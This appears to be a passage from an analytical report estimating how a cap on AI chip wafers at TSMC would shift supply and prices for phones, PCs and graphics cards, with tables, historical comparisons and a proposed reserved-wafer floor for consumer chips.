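The danger to other customers grows as AI's share rises. Let *a* be AI's share of the node and *c* the share of all wafers that the cap removes. If AI customers keep all their wafers, other customers lose

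c ÷ (1 − a)

of theirs, until they have none left. With AI at 60% and a 20% cut, that is 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or half. With AI at 86%, a cut of only 14% could remove every non-AI wafer. Halving AI's wafers on the same node would instead allow other customers to have four times as many as before.

A cap on total wafers can hurt other customers even if it doesn't reduce production. Suppose governments freeze the node's output at 100 wafers while AI takes 60, and AI demand then rises to 86. If AI customers get priority, everyone else falls from 40 wafers to 14, because TSMC can't add capacity to meet the extra demand. For phone makers, this freeze could be worse than an immediate 20% cut shared equally.

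Under a total cap, AI customers would probably get at least some priority unless the rules prevented it. They could pay much more per wafer, and Nvidia's N3 orders are reportedly binding. TSMC also has reasons to protect Apple, a steady customer, but smaller phone and PC chip companies have less influence. Non-AI customers would keep all their wafers only if the rules or contracts reserved them.

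### Idle lines and cheaper wafers

Phone and PC makers might not want all the wafers that an AI cap freed. An analyst suggested that TSMC's customers as a whole want 30–50% more wafers than they get. If the same were true of the non-AI customers in the example, they would take 52 to 60 of the 70 wafers available, and 10 to 18 would go unused. On the node where AI started at 86 wafers, they would take 18 to 21 of the 57 available, and more than a third of the node's capacity would go unused.

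Idle lines raise the cost of every wafer TSMC still makes, because depreciation, about 45% of its cost of revenue, stays the same when output falls. If the node runs at 62% of capacity, each wafer costs about 28% more. On a node that earned the 66.4% gross margin TSMC reported for the third quarter of 2026, the margin would fall to about 57% at unchanged prices. TSMC would remain very profitable, so it could afford either to cut prices to attract orders or to keep prices the same and accept some idle capacity.

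Cheaper wafers would make little difference to the price of a phone. With the earlier figures, a 20% cut in the price of an N3 wafer would save about $7 on a phone processor. Phone makers would benefit more from being able to order enough N3 chips, and to use them in cheaper models once they had finished the designs.

### What happened when TSMC lost orders before

TSMC has lost large orders twice in recent years. In 2020 it replaced them almost immediately, and in 2022–23 it could not.

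Because of US export restrictions, TSMC stopped taking new orders from China's Huawei on 15 May 2020 and planned no shipments after 15 September, Taipei Times (2020) reported. Huawei was its second-largest customer, with 14% of its revenue in 2019 according to Gizchina. Some of those orders were temporary, because Huawei was stockpiling chips in case the restrictions tightened. Even so, the loss was not much smaller than the 17–19% of revenue TSMC earned from AI accelerators in 2025.

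TSMC's revenue rose from $10.4 billion in the second quarter of 2020 to $12.1 billion in the third, which may include a rush of Huawei orders before the deadline. It reached $12.7 billion in the fourth quarter, the first full quarter without Huawei. On TSMC's *Q4 2020 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2021), Huang said its fabs' utilisation was extremely high that quarter. HPC revenue fell 14% from the previous quarter, but smartphone revenue rose 13% as other companies launched 5G phones.

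TSMC raised its 2020 revenue forecast while it was losing Huawei as a customer. In April it expected revenue to grow 15–19%, and on its *Q3 2020 Earnings Call* (2020) in October it expected about 30%. It also spent $17.2 billion on fabs and equipment in 2020, more than it had first planned, and budgeted $25–28 billion for 2021.

The Huawei case is encouraging for phone buyers because the freed capacity went quickly to other customers. But people who would have bought a Huawei phone could buy another brand, which might also contain a TSMC chip. The market researcher Omdia suggested that Huawei might switch to MediaTek processors, which TSMC also makes. An AI cap, by contrast, would remove demand for chips without creating equal demand for phones. TSMC's customers were also stocking up in 2020 because of the pandemic, whereas TSMC was planning cautiously for consumer demand in 2027.

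In 2020, carmakers' suppliers cut their orders until the third quarter, then wanted more chips in the fourth, when other customers had already filled many of TSMC's lines. TSMC made the resulting shortage of car chips its top priority but couldn't solve it immediately. Phone makers that reduced their orders before a cap took effect could have a similar problem if other customers took the capacity before they wanted it back.

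The 2022 fall in orders was closer to what an AI cap might cause. On the *Q3 2022 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2022), Wei said that weak phone and PC sales and delays to customers' products would leave N7 and its variant N6 underused for several quarters. He called the problem cyclical and expected demand to recover in the second half of 2023. TSMC also planned to attract new products to N7, such as wireless chips.

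N7 had not recovered by the third quarter of 2023. It brought in 16% of wafer revenue, down from 26% a year earlier, while total revenue fell 14.6% to $17.3 billion, according to TSMC (2023). If wafers made up the same share of total revenue in both years, N7 revenue fell by nearly half. Some of the decline probably came from customers moving to newer nodes, since N5 revenue rose by about 13% under the same assumption. New customers could not fill the gap in a year, even though the production lines were available.

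TSMC responded by investing less in the node that had lost orders. It adjusted a planned N7 expansion in Kaohsiung but kept its plan for a 28 nm line there, Taipei Times (2022) reported. It also cut its 2022 capital spending from about $40 billion to $36 billion. Only about half of that cut was due to lower demand, and the rest was due to delays in tool deliveries. N3 continued on schedule, and TSMC expected to fill it in 2023.

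If a cap took AI orders away from N3, TSMC would probably respond as it did with N7, by delaying or shrinking some of the N3 fabs it plans to open in 2027 and 2028. It would continue with N2, where phone companies are large customers. Weak demand for N3 would not necessarily lower its prices, since Huang told investors in 2022–23 that TSMC would keep "selling its value", its phrase for its pricing.

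### Fewer fabs and slower new nodes

AI orders now justify much more construction than phone orders alone ever did. *TSMC postQ* (Qasim and Tyagi, 2026) reports that TSMC plans to spend $60–64 billion in 2026, about $8 billion more than analysts had expected, and to put more of it into N2 and advanced packaging. It attributes the strong demand mainly to AI. TSMC's share price fell after the announcement because investors worried about the spending, so they would probably welcome a cut to it if AI orders fell.

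How much a cap would reduce TSMC's investment depends on whether it removes existing revenue or expected growth. In 2021 TSMC said that it normally spends about 35% of its revenue on fabs and equipment, and more when it expects to grow quickly. If its revenue grows 44% in 2026, as it forecasts, investment of $60–64 billion would be 34–36% of revenue. Accelerators bring in about a fifth of revenue, so halving their production would reduce revenue by about a tenth and, at the same ratio, investment by about $6 billion.

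A cap that ended the growth in AI chips would cut investment further, because TSMC builds fabs for the demand it expects several years later. Investment could fall to roughly the $36 billion TSMC spent in 2022, before AI orders surged, though that amount would buy less capacity now because tools and buildings have become more expensive.

Lower investment would take a few years to affect consumers. TSMC has already built the shell of its second Arizona fab, and new projects take three to five years to reach full output, so a cap in 2027 would reduce capacity mainly after 2029. Until then, phone and PC makers would get the wafers AI companies had given up. After that, N3 capacity would be smaller than without the cap, but phone and PC makers would face much less competition for it and could still get more wafers than they do now.

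The larger risk to phones is that new nodes would arrive more slowly. Each node costs more to develop and equip than the last, and fewer customers would share the cost. But Apple helped to finance earlier nodes before AI became important. According to Kundojjala and colleagues, TSMC's capital investment averaged $2.4 billion a year from 2005 to 2009, before Apple became a customer. Between 2014 and 2020, Apple's orders led TSMC to invest $60–80 billion in leading-edge capacity. Kundojjala and colleagues argue that TSMC could not have developed new processes so quickly without the demand from about 200 million iPhones a year.

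Kundojjala and colleagues expect Apple, which now spends $24 billion a year at TSMC, to take two-thirds of A14, so that node has a large buyer even without AI. A16 is the process most at risk, and phones will skip it. Research costs also give no reason to expect node development to stop suddenly. TSMC spent just over $8 billion on research and development in 2025, about 7% of its revenue, and a 10% fall in revenue would raise that share by less than a percentage point.

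Phone orders paid for a new node every two or three years before the AI boom, which suggests they could do so again, but it doesn't show that they could pay for construction at the present rate. Apple's $24 billion is well under half of what TSMC plans to invest in 2026, and TSMC needs most of Apple's money for wages, materials and other costs.

TSMC also invested cautiously after orders fell in 2022, and Chiam and colleagues blame that caution for some of the shortage that followed. If governments imposed a cap and later lifted it, another shortage could follow. AI demand could return within months, while TSMC would need years to build the fabs it had cancelled, and phone makers would again compete with AI companies for too few wafers.

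A cap on accelerators or AI wafers would still let TSMC add capacity for phones if phones needed it. Under a cap on total wafers, building more leading-edge fabs would not increase output. TSMC would have a reason to shift its allowance to newer nodes, where each wafer earns more, so customers on N5 could lose capacity.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty could slow new nodes directly by monitoring or prohibiting research into better ways to fabricate "AI-relevant chips". Since TSMC develops most nodes for both phones and data centres, a prohibition would be hard to enforce without also stopping the next generation of phone processors. Officials could allow work on processes with only consumer uses, but TSMC would then have to develop them separately and pay for them from consumer sales.

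### If the cap applies only to TSMC

A cap on TSMC alone would encourage customers to go elsewhere, but other manufacturers could replace only part of what AI companies lost. If a cap halved AI's use of N3 from about a million wafers a year, Samsung's planned 2 nm capacity of about 250,000 a year would cover at most half of the loss, and Samsung needs some of that capacity for its own phones and existing customers. Samsung's lower yields would further reduce the number of working chips. Kundojjala and colleagues put its 3 nm yields at 30–40%, compared with more than 80% at TSMC, and large accelerator dies usually yield worse than small ones.

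Intel needs most of its newest capacity for its own processors. If AI companies paid enough for part of that capacity, Intel might make fewer PC chips. A cap that freed TSMC wafers for PCs could therefore leave fewer Intel wafers for them, although Intel could then order more from TSMC.

Under a total wafer cap on TSMC alone, phone and PC companies would have more reason to leave than AI companies, because they would probably lose more wafers. Leaving would also be easier for them, because their dies are smaller. Kundojjala and colleagues think Intel's 18A-P process could make Apple's basic Mac processors, at 150–170 mm² each, with a yield of 70% or more. But they estimate that moving its chips from TSMC would cost Apple $2–5 billion in redesign and testing, and that its products would be inferior for two or three years while the new foundry improved its yields. Most phone chip companies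 could not afford that as easily as Apple.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would avoid much of this shift by giving quotas to the main chip-producing countries. Their examples, which don't include China, are the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, so the quotas would cover Intel and Samsung as well as TSMC.

Chinese fabs could gain some orders, but they can't soon replace TSMC's most advanced production because Dutch and American restrictions stop ASML from selling them EUV machines. SMIC, China's largest foundry, raised its capital spending by 32% to $6.6 billion in 2022, when most other foundries were cutting back, according to TechPowerUp. That was still less than a fifth of what TSMC spent that year. Over time, a cap on TSMC alone would give Chinese chip companies a larger share of a smaller market, and China would have little reason to accept a limit of its own.

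Scher and colleagues therefore want the United States and China to join together, and propose a separate arrangement for Taiwan because its status would complicate membership. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it already accepts nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar agreement could let inspectors into TSMC's fabs without requiring China to recognise Taiwan as a state.

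## Which phones and PCs would be squeezed first

If governments capped all leading-edge wafers and AI customers kept their priority, gaming graphics cards and Android phones would probably run short first, and iPhones last. The cheapest phones and today's consoles mostly use older processes that the cap wouldn't cover. The order depends on which process a device's chips use, how much more its maker could pay for a wafer, whether an older process or another foundry would do, and the maker's standing with TSMC.

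The 2026 shortage only partly shows which devices would be squeezed first, because phone and PC makers were short of memory chips as well as wafers that year. Higher memory prices hurt cheap phones most. The clearest evidence of a wafer shortage comes from Apple, which couldn't get enough processors for phones that sold better than it had planned.

### Which node each device uses

A total wafer cap affects a device directly only if its main chip uses N5, N3 or N2.

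| Device | Process for its main chip |
|---|---|
| iPhones and flagship Android phones | N3, with the newest moving to N2 |
| Mid-range Android phones | Mostly the N5 family; some use Samsung's 4 nm process |
| Budget phones | Mostly N6 (an improved N7) or older processes |
| Macs | N3, with the newest moving to N2 |
| PCs with AMD processors | N5 family for current Ryzen chips |
| PCs with Intel processors | N3 for Lunar Lake and Arrow Lake; Intel's own fabs for many others |
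| Gaming graphics cards | N5 family for Nvidia's RTX 50 and AMD's Radeon RX 9000 series |
| Consoles | N7 or N6 for the PlayStation 5 and Xbox Series X; Samsung makes the Switch 2's chip |

If a cap removed 10% of all leading-edge wafers, TSMC might cut each node by the same percentage. By the formula from the 100-wafer example, non-AI customers would then lose 25% of their wafers on N3, where AI takes about 60%, and 12–14% on N5, where AI probably takes 15–30%. If AI reaches 86% of N3 in 2027, as SemiAnalysis forecast, the loss on that node would rise to 71%. Makers of flagship phones, Macs and some Intel PCs would therefore lose a much larger share of their wafers than makers of mid-range phones and graphics cards.

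TSMC has a reason to cut unequally, though. If it can start only a fixed number of wafers, it earns most by starting the expensive ones, and N5 wafers are the cheapest of the three. If TSMC starts 1.8 million N3 wafers and 2.6 million N5 wafers a year, as assumed earlier, a 10% cut is 440,000 wafers. Taking them all from N5 would cost non-AI customers there 20–24% of their supply, while N3 customers would lose nothing. A cut that falls mostly on N5 seems more likely than an equal one, since TSMC is already converting N5 lines to N3. It would probably not cut N5 alone, because AI customers would still want more N3 wafers than they had.

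### What a more expensive wafer adds to each device

The extra cost per device is the rise in the wafer price divided by the number of working dies per wafer. A $10,000 rise adds $20 to each phone if a wafer has 500 working dies, or about $17 with the 580 assumed earlier. That rise would be half the assumed price of an N3 wafer, much more than the 15% that TechNode reported for late 2026.

How much such an increase matters depends on what the maker earns from each device. The next table compares five products, using these prices:

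- Flagship phone: Apple's average wholesale price for an iPhone was $927 in the March quarter of 2026, according to TechInsights' *Apple Q1 2026* (2026).
- Cheaper phone: Xiaomi's average price was $222 in the third quarter of 2026, a record for the company, according to 72news.ru's *Спрос ИИ на память обвалил мировой прогноз поставок смартфонов* (2026). This average covers everything from budget phones to flagships.
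- Laptop: the market research firm IDC expects the average PC to cost $1,331 in 2027, 15.7% more than in 2026, according to IT之家's *IDC 预计：智能手机、个人电脑出货将连续 2 年出现双位数百分比下滑* (2026). That makes the 2026 average about $1,150. The chip is 160 mm², like Apple's basic Mac processors.
- Graphics card: Nvidia launched the RTX 5070 in 2025 at $549, with a die of about 263 mm².
- Accelerator: $40,000 for a Rubin GPU, which is an assumption. Nvidia's prices vary by customer.

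Gross profit is the price minus the cost of making the product. Apple's gross margin on products was 40.1% in the June quarter, according to the call transcript in Snell (2026), *One last time, this is Tim*. Without a one-off gain from tariff refunds, it was about 37.5%. The table uses 37.5% for the iPhone and the laptop, and assumed margins of 10% for the cheaper phone, 40% for the graphics card and 70% for the accelerator. Both phones have a 100 mm² processor, and every die has the same defect rate as before.

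| Product | Devices per wafer | Added cost if a wafer costs $10,000 more | Revenue per wafer | Gross profit per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | 580 | $17 | $538,000 | $202,000 |
| Cheaper phone | 580 | $17 | $129,000 | $13,000 |
| Laptop | 330 | $30 | $380,000 | $142,000 |
| Graphics card | 175 | $57 | $96,000 | $38,000 |
| Rubin GPU, counting only its own dies | 22 | $455 | $880,000 | $616,000 |
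| Rubin GPU, counting every N3 chip in the system | 6.4 | $1,560 | $256,000 | $179,000 |

The $10,000 increase would cut gross profit by about 5% on an iPhone, 7% on the laptop, 26% on the graphics card and 78% on the cheaper phone. The maker of the cheaper phone would have to raise its price or stop selling it. Most of the PC industry would lose a larger share of its profit than the laptop figure shows, because few makers of Windows laptops earn Apple's margins.

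Most Android phone makers buy finished chips from Qualcomm or MediaTek, not wafers. Qualcomm's chip division earned $2.14 billion before tax on revenue of $9.02 billion in the quarter to late September 2026, according to Aktiencheck's *Qualcomm* (2026). At that 24% margin, an extra $17 per die would wipe out the profit on any phone chip that sells for less than about $73, unless Qualcomm raised the price. Flagship chips sell for well above that, so Qualcomm would have a reason to put scarce wafers into them and let cheaper chips run short.

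### Do AI companies always outbid phone makers?

PC Gamer reduced the contest for TSMC's wafers to who will pay the most, and concluded that AI outbids everyone. The table supports this for cheaper phones and graphics cards, because a wafer of Rubin GPUs earns many times the gross profit of a wafer of chips for either, by both ways of counting.

The claim is much weaker against Apple. Nvidia earns about three times as much per wafer as Apple if only the dies in the GPU count. Including the other N3 chips in a Rubin system lowers Nvidia's gross profit per wafer to $179,000, slightly below Apple's $202,000. The $179,000 figure is too low, because it counts the wafers for the other chips but not the money Nvidia earns from them. If those chips brought in another $20,000 per GPU at the same margin, Nvidia would earn about $269,000 per wafer. That would put Nvidia ahead, but the price and yield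 assumptions are too rough to be sure of a lead that small.

Apple might bid less for a wafer than the profit it makes on one. If it lost some N3 wafers, it might sell an older phone to the same customers for, say, $100 less, and each lost wafer would cost it $58,000 instead of $202,000. This option is less useful under a total wafer cap, because the older phone's chip also needs an N5 or N3 wafer, which counts toward the cap.

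Apple may also be able to bid more. It raised the price of the iPhone 17 by $100 in the autumn as memory became more expensive, according to The Indian Express' *Apple forecasts margin drop in holiday quarter as rising memory costs bite*. A $100 increase on 580 phones would pay for a wafer that cost $58,000 more, nearly four times today's assumed price. Apple also earns services revenue after it sells a phone, about $12 in the June quarter for each of its 2.5 billion active devices, although many buyers of a new iPhone were already paying for those services on an old one.

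This arithmetic leaves out the higher prices that AI companies could probably charge under a cap. Accelerators would become scarcer, and cloud providers were already short of them. Phone buyers, by contrast, can wait a year to replace a phone. As the cap tightened, Nvidia's profit per wafer would therefore tend to rise, while Apple's would rise less or fall.

So AI companies would outbid makers of cheap phones at almost any wafer price. They would outbid Apple for only some of its wafers, and only at prices TSMC has shown no wish to charge. TSMC doesn't auction wafers anyway. If AI customers have priority, consumer companies compete mainly with each other for the remaining wafers, and Apple can pay far more than the rest.

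Graphics cards are a special case because the company that sells them often sells accelerators too. Nvidia makes Blackwell GPUs and RTX 50 cards on the same family of processes, so it can move wafers from one to the other without outbidding anyone. A wafer of accelerators earns about 16 times the gross profit of a wafer of RTX 5070s, using Rubin's figures as a stand-in for Blackwell's. Shortages of CoWoS and HBM have partly protected gaming cards, as they did phones. A cap tight enough to make wafers the main limit would remove that protection.

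### Older nodes, other foundries and standing with TSMC

A phone maker that can't get one processor can often buy another. MediaTek and Qualcomm already sell chips made on N6 and older processes, so the maker of a mid-range phone could use one of those in its next model without waiting for a new chip design. The phone would be slower and use more power. Flagship phones can't make this switch, because their buyers are paying for the newest processor.

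TSMC's older production lines may not have much spare capacity. Its N7 family brought in about $4.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from an average of about $3.7 billion a quarter in 2025. TSMC has also been sharing N7 capacity with newer nodes. If many phone makers moved to N6 at once, budget phones could face a shortage of processors even though the cap didn't apply to them.

Samsung is less exposed to a cap than other Android makers because it can put processors from its own fabs into its phones. Intel can also make PC processors in its own fabs, but that doesn't guarantee PC buyers priority. On its October 2025 earnings call, Intel said that its older processes were short of capacity and that it would prioritize server chips over entry-level PC processors. AMD has no fabs of its own. If TSMC treated some of AMD's server chips as AI products, those would keep their wafers and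 AMD's PC chips would bear more of the cut.

Apple has the strongest position with TSMC of any consumer company. In 2024 its operations chief, Jeff Williams, reportedly visited TSMC to negotiate for all of N2's early output, according to AppleInsider. The result isn't public, but analysts put Apple's share of N2 at about half. Qualcomm and MediaTek are smaller customers, and both now have reasons to care less about phones. In September 2026 Qualcomm signed an agreement that lets Amazon buy up to $60 billion of its AI chips and other data-centre products, according to CNA's *Qualcomm's smartphone chip sales miss estimates, shares fall*. Qualcomm wants $15 billion a year in data-centre revenue by its 2029 financial year. Under a cap that favoured AI, Qualcomm would keep its priority for data-centre chips but lose it for phone chips.

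### What Apple and Qualcomm told investors in 2026

Apple complained of processor shortages for most of the year. In January, Tim Cook, then chief executive, said the company couldn't get enough 3 nm chips for the iPhone (Fortune, 2026). In April, he said the limits on iPhone supply were "primarily driven" by the availability of advanced nodes (MacRumors, *Apple's Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026).

By July, Apple expected supply limits to increase significantly in the September quarter and to affect iPhones, Macs and iPads. iClarified's *Apple Details Supply Constraints, Memory Costs, and Siri AI Plans* (2026) reported that Macs were most affected and that Apple attributed the shortage to limited availability of advanced nodes, not a fault at a supplier. Apple also said it had little flexibility in its supply chain to get more processors (Oreskovic, *Tim Cook signed off on his final Apple earnings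 call*, 2026).

Apple's July forecast allows a rough estimate of what the shortage cost. Apple expected growth to slow from 16% to between 9% and 11%, and attributed about 2.5 percentage points of the slowdown to exchange rates. It explained the remaining 2.5 to 4.5 points mainly by tighter supply. Revenue in the same quarter of 2025 was about $102 billion, so the extra shortage cost Apple roughly $2.6–4.6 billion in sales. If all of those sales had been iPhones at $927 each, Apple was missing 2.8–5 million phones, whose chips would take 4,800–8,600 wafers. TSMC probably made around half a million N3 wafers that quarter, so Apple could have lost billions of dollars in sales because it lacked 1–2% of N3's output. Some of the missing products were Macs, whose larger chips would raise the number of wafers somewhat.

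This doesn't prove that TSMC took wafers from Apple to give to Nvidia. Phone companies had ordered processors for a year of slow growth, but Apple's iPhone revenue then rose 22% in the June quarter, and Apple asked for more wafers than it had booked. TSMC might have found the extra wafers in a normal year, but N3 was full in 2026, so even its best consumer customer had to wait. Under a total cap, consumer companies would be worse off than Apple was in 2026, because they would receive less than they had booked.

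Apple's revenue still rose 12% in the September quarter, above its own forecast, and Mac revenue rose 24%. In the December quarter, limits on Macs and iPads came mainly from memory, according to *苹果财报会实录* (刘蕊, 2026), a Chinese transcript of the November call. Apple also couldn't meet demand for its first folding phone, the iPhone Duo, and John Ternus, who succeeded Cook in September, wouldn't predict when supply would catch up. The reports don't link this shortage to wafers, and a new kind of phone can be hard to build for other reasons.

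Apple's staggered launch of the iPhone 18 is at best weak evidence that it was rationing N2 wafers. Apple launched only the Pro models in September 2026 and left the standard iPhone 18 until the first half of 2027, according to NDTV Profit's *Apple's Tightening Margins Overshadow Upbeat Holiday Forecast*. A company short of wafers would also put its most expensive phones first, but Apple probably had another reason. Analysts told Reuters that it was spreading out its launches to smooth its revenue over the year, and it must have settled the schedule well before the shortage became severe.

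Qualcomm's results are harder to interpret. Its handset revenue fell 26% from a year earlier, to $5.14 billion, in the quarter to September. CNA attributes this to sluggish demand and Apple's switch from Qualcomm's modems to its own. Qualcomm's chief executive, Cristiano Amon, mentioned "this memory thing" and said Android phone sales had begun to rise from one quarter to the next. So Qualcomm's problem in 2026 was mostly weaker demand from phone makers, while Apple couldn't get enough chips.

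Qualcomm is raising its prices because its suppliers are charging more, and expects the full effect on its chip division's gross margins in the second half of its 2027 financial year (about April to September 2027). Phone makers will therefore feel any rise in wafer prices gradually, and much later than the rise in memory prices.

### Why 2026 was mainly a memory shortage

On 2 December 2026 IDC forecast that worldwide phone shipments would fall 14% in 2026, to 1.09 billion, and that the average price would rise 28.7%, to $586. It expected PC shipments to fall 13.9%, to 255 million. Mediasat's *IDC* (2026) reports that IDC mainly blames a memory shortage. AI data centres use large amounts of DRAM and of NAND flash, which stores files. Multi-year contracts and AI orders now take up about half of memory makers' capacity, and average DRAM and NAND prices rose 47% and 63% in the second quarter.

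IDC also lists rising SoC prices among the lesser causes, so wafer prices account for some of the increase, but they can't account for much of it. The average phone cost about $455 in 2025, so the increase in 2026 is about $131. A 15% rise in the price of an N3 wafer adds $5 to a phone, and a doubling would add $34. A budget phone with an N6 chip doesn't use an N3 wafer.

Rising memory costs affect cheap phones most because every phone needs some memory, whatever its price. Suppose a phone contains $20 of DRAM and $20 of flash. The second quarter's price rises alone would add $22, slightly more than a $10,000 rise in the wafer price would. That is 2.4% of the price of a $927 iPhone and 11% of the price of a $200 phone. More expensive phones have more memory, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million* (2026) reports Counterpoint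 Research's findings that phone makers have raised prices, reduced the memory in some models and dropped others that earned too little.

IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. It expects total shipments to fall by less, from 1.27 billion to 953 million, which implies that shipments of phones at $200 or more will rise slightly, from about 737 million to 773 million. Some of these are the same models at higher prices, because a phone that cost $180 in 2025 may cost $220 in 2027. Even so, the decline is among phones that are less likely to contain an N5, N3 or N2 chip.

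The average phone price also rises because fewer cheap phones are sold. IDC expects it to reach $682 in 2027, 50% above 2025. If phones under $200 cost $140 on average in both years, the average for all other phones rises from about $683 to $808, or 18%. Individual models probably rise by more than that, because some phones that used to cost under $200 move into the more expensive group and pull down its average. IDC assumes the major brands will raise their prices by 10–30%.

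Android phones account for most of the expected decline in phone shipments. IDC expects Android shipments to fall 21.4% in 2026 and another 15.8% in 2027, while iPhone shipments fall only 2.8% in 2027. It expects total phone shipments in 2027 to fall 20.1% in the Middle East and Africa but 3% in the United States, where expensive phones have a larger share and phone networks help customers pay for them over time. A wafer shortage would instead leave the most expensive phones in short supply and hardly affect budget phones. That would fit Apple's trouble in the first half of 2026, but not the worldwide decline in shipments.

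TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026) attributes the slump in PC shipments to memory, and IDC expects only 227 million PCs in 2027. Apple sold more Macs in its 2026 financial year than in any year before, despite being short of N3 processors for part of that year. Memory shrank the overall market, while wafer supply limited Apple's growth.

The exact numbers are uncertain because IDC has revised its forecasts several times. In May it forecast that phone shipments would fall 13.9% in 2026. It changed that to 16.7% in August (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*) and to 14% in December. Its forecast for 2027 went from a 2.9% fall to a 12.6% fall, while Counterpoint expects a 6% fall. All of these forecasts have the market shrinking, and IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3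 2026* (2026) reports a fall that has already happened.

Making fewer phones won't do much to end the memory shortage. Chiam and colleagues calculated in March that a 10% fall in consumer shipments would free only about 3% of the year's DRAM, and thought that memory makers had already planned for a fall of 10–15%. A cap on total wafer output that protected AI customers wouldn't help either, because those customers would make as many accelerators as before and need as much HBM. Phone and PC makers would then be short of both wafers and memory.

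### The likely order

The ranking below assumes a cap that cuts output of N5, N3 and N2 wafers by 10–20% and lets AI customers keep their wafers. It orders devices by the share of their supply they would lose, and leaves out memory. The confidence level is for a device's place in the ranking.

| Order | Device | Main reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gaming graphics cards | Nvidia and AMD earn far more from accelerators made on the same family of processes | Medium. A shortage of CoWoS or HBM would leave more wafers for cards. |
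| 2 | Mid-range Android phones on the N5 family | Thin profits, and TSMC has most reason to cut N5 | Low to medium. They would come after flagships if TSMC cut every node equally. |
| 3 | Flagship Android phones | Full nodes, and chip suppliers with less influence than Apple | Medium |
| 4 | PCs with AMD processors | AMD would probably favour its servers and accelerators | Medium |
| 5 | Macs and iPads | Apple has good standing and high profits, but would probably put iPhones first | Medium |
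| 6 | PCs with Intel processors | Only some depend on TSMC for their main chip, and Intel has its own fabs | Low. Intel may put servers first. |
| 7 | iPhones | High profit per wafer and about half of N2 | High |
| 8 | Today's consoles | The cap doesn't count N7 or N6 wafers | High, until makers launch consoles with newer chips |
| 9 | Budget phones | Older processes, so any effect is indirect | High for wafers, though memory hits them first |

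Graphics cards would be squeezed first because the companies that decide whether to cut them would gain from doing so. Nvidia could protect gaming as insurance against a fall in AI demand, much as TSMC values Apple. But that would mean giving up a great deal of profit, so Nvidia would probably keep its cards on sale and make fewer of them, cutting the cheaper ones first.

The order of the two Android classes could easily reverse. If TSMC cut N5 most, mid-range phones would lose more wafers, but many of their makers could switch to N6 chips, so shoppers would mostly see slower phones rather than shortages. If it cut N3 by the same percentage as N5, flagships would lose about twice as much. Flagship makers could then keep older models on sale for longer or, like Apple with the iPhone 17, charge more.

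iPhones are the safest of the devices that use these nodes, but 2026 has shown that they aren't immune. Apple would probably protect its most profitable products first. The $599 MacBook Neo brings in much less per chip than a MacBook Pro, and Apple was still struggling to meet demand for the Neo in July. School districts and first-time Mac buyers, who have bought many of them, might therefore notice a cap before buyers of an iPhone Pro did.

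Timing could change which devices are squeezed. IDC expects memory to stay tight through 2027, with some relief in the second half of 2028, and phone shipments to grow 3.1% that year. Android makers would then want more processors, while AI would probably be taking a larger share of leading-edge wafers than in 2026. TSMC's new N3 fabs would be adding wafers by then, but a total cap would prevent that, so a lack of processors could limit phone makers as they recovered from the memory shortage.

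## Could wafers be reserved for consumer chips?

Governments could reserve wafers for phone and PC chips, but no existing American or European law would do it at TSMC's fabs in Taiwan. Apple and other large buyers can already reserve wafers for themselves by contract. If a treaty or law capped all leading-edge wafers, the most dependable way to protect consumer chips would probably be for it to also require TSMC to offer a minimum number of wafer starts on each node for non-AI chips. At late-2026 output, a minimum that covered flagship phones and the newest PCs would take roughly 28–38% of N3 and 26–33% of N2.

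### How large a floor would have to be

The table estimates one year's wafer needs, using the earlier figures of 580 phone processors or 330 laptop processors per wafer. Kundojjala and colleagues put iPhone sales at around 200 million a year. The other device counts are assumptions. The two PC rows total about two-fifths of the 255 million PCs IDC expects for 2026.

| Devices | Number a year | Wafers, low estimate | Wafers, high estimate |
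|---|---|---|---|
| iPhones | 200 million | 345,000 | 485,000 |
| Flagship Android phones | 150 million | 259,000 | 259,000 |
| Macs | 30 million | 91,000 | 245,000 |
| Other PCs with an N3 or N2 processor | 70 million | 212,000 | 212,000 |
| Total | 450 million | 907,000 | 1,201,000 |

The low estimate divides the number of devices by the number of working chips per wafer. For Apple, the high estimate divides what the company paid TSMC in 2025, $9.7 billion for A-series wafers and $4.9 billion for M-series, by $20,000 per wafer. The result is two-thirds higher than the low estimate, partly because iPads use the same chips and the largest Mac processors are several times the size of the basic one. But some of the money bought older chips that a floor might not cover, so the true number probably lies between the two estimates.

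The rates reported for late 2026 are 180,000 wafers a month on N3 and about 95,000 on N2, which would come to about 2.16 million and 1.14 million a year. If half of the phones use N2, while the other half and all the PCs use N3, the floor would be 605,000 to 829,000 wafers on N3 and 302,000 to 372,000 on N2.

Such a floor would have changed little in 2026, when AI left about 40% of N3 for everything else. A floor set at the high estimate would already have been tight, though, because ordinary servers need part of that 40%. If AI takes 86% of N3 in 2027, as SemiAnalysis has forecast, other customers will get at most half of what the floor requires.

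Reserving wafers for consumer chips would leave AI companies with fewer. If a cap cut N3 output by 20%, to 1.73 million wafers, and AI customers kept priority, they would still get their 1.3 million, leaving about 430,000 for everyone else. With a minimum reserved for consumer chips, AI customers would get at most 0.9 to 1.1 million, 13–31% fewer than before.

Lawmakers could write the floor as a number of wafers or as a share of output. On a node with 100 wafers, a floor of 30 wafers and a floor of 30% are the same at first. If the cap later cuts the node's output to 60 wafers, the fixed number still gives phone and PC makers 30, but the percentage gives them 18. If output instead doubles, as N2's may in 2027, the percentage gives them 60, which is probably more than they want. A fixed number works better if the cap tightens, but someone has to revise it as phones move to newer nodes.

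### Reserving wafers by contract

Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays for an agreed number of wafers whether or not it takes them, and the supplier commits to delivering them. The buyer often pays part of the price in advance. The two companies set the terms and use order and delivery records to check each other's compliance, and courts or arbitrators settle disputes.

Memory makers have taken this further than TSMC is known to have. They and their customers used to rely on handshake deals, but both now want binding contracts of up to five years, according to Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips*. Customers prepay 25–30% of the cost or help pay for new factories. SK Hynix has sold all its DRAM and HBM through 2029, and Micron has presold at least $150 billion of memory.

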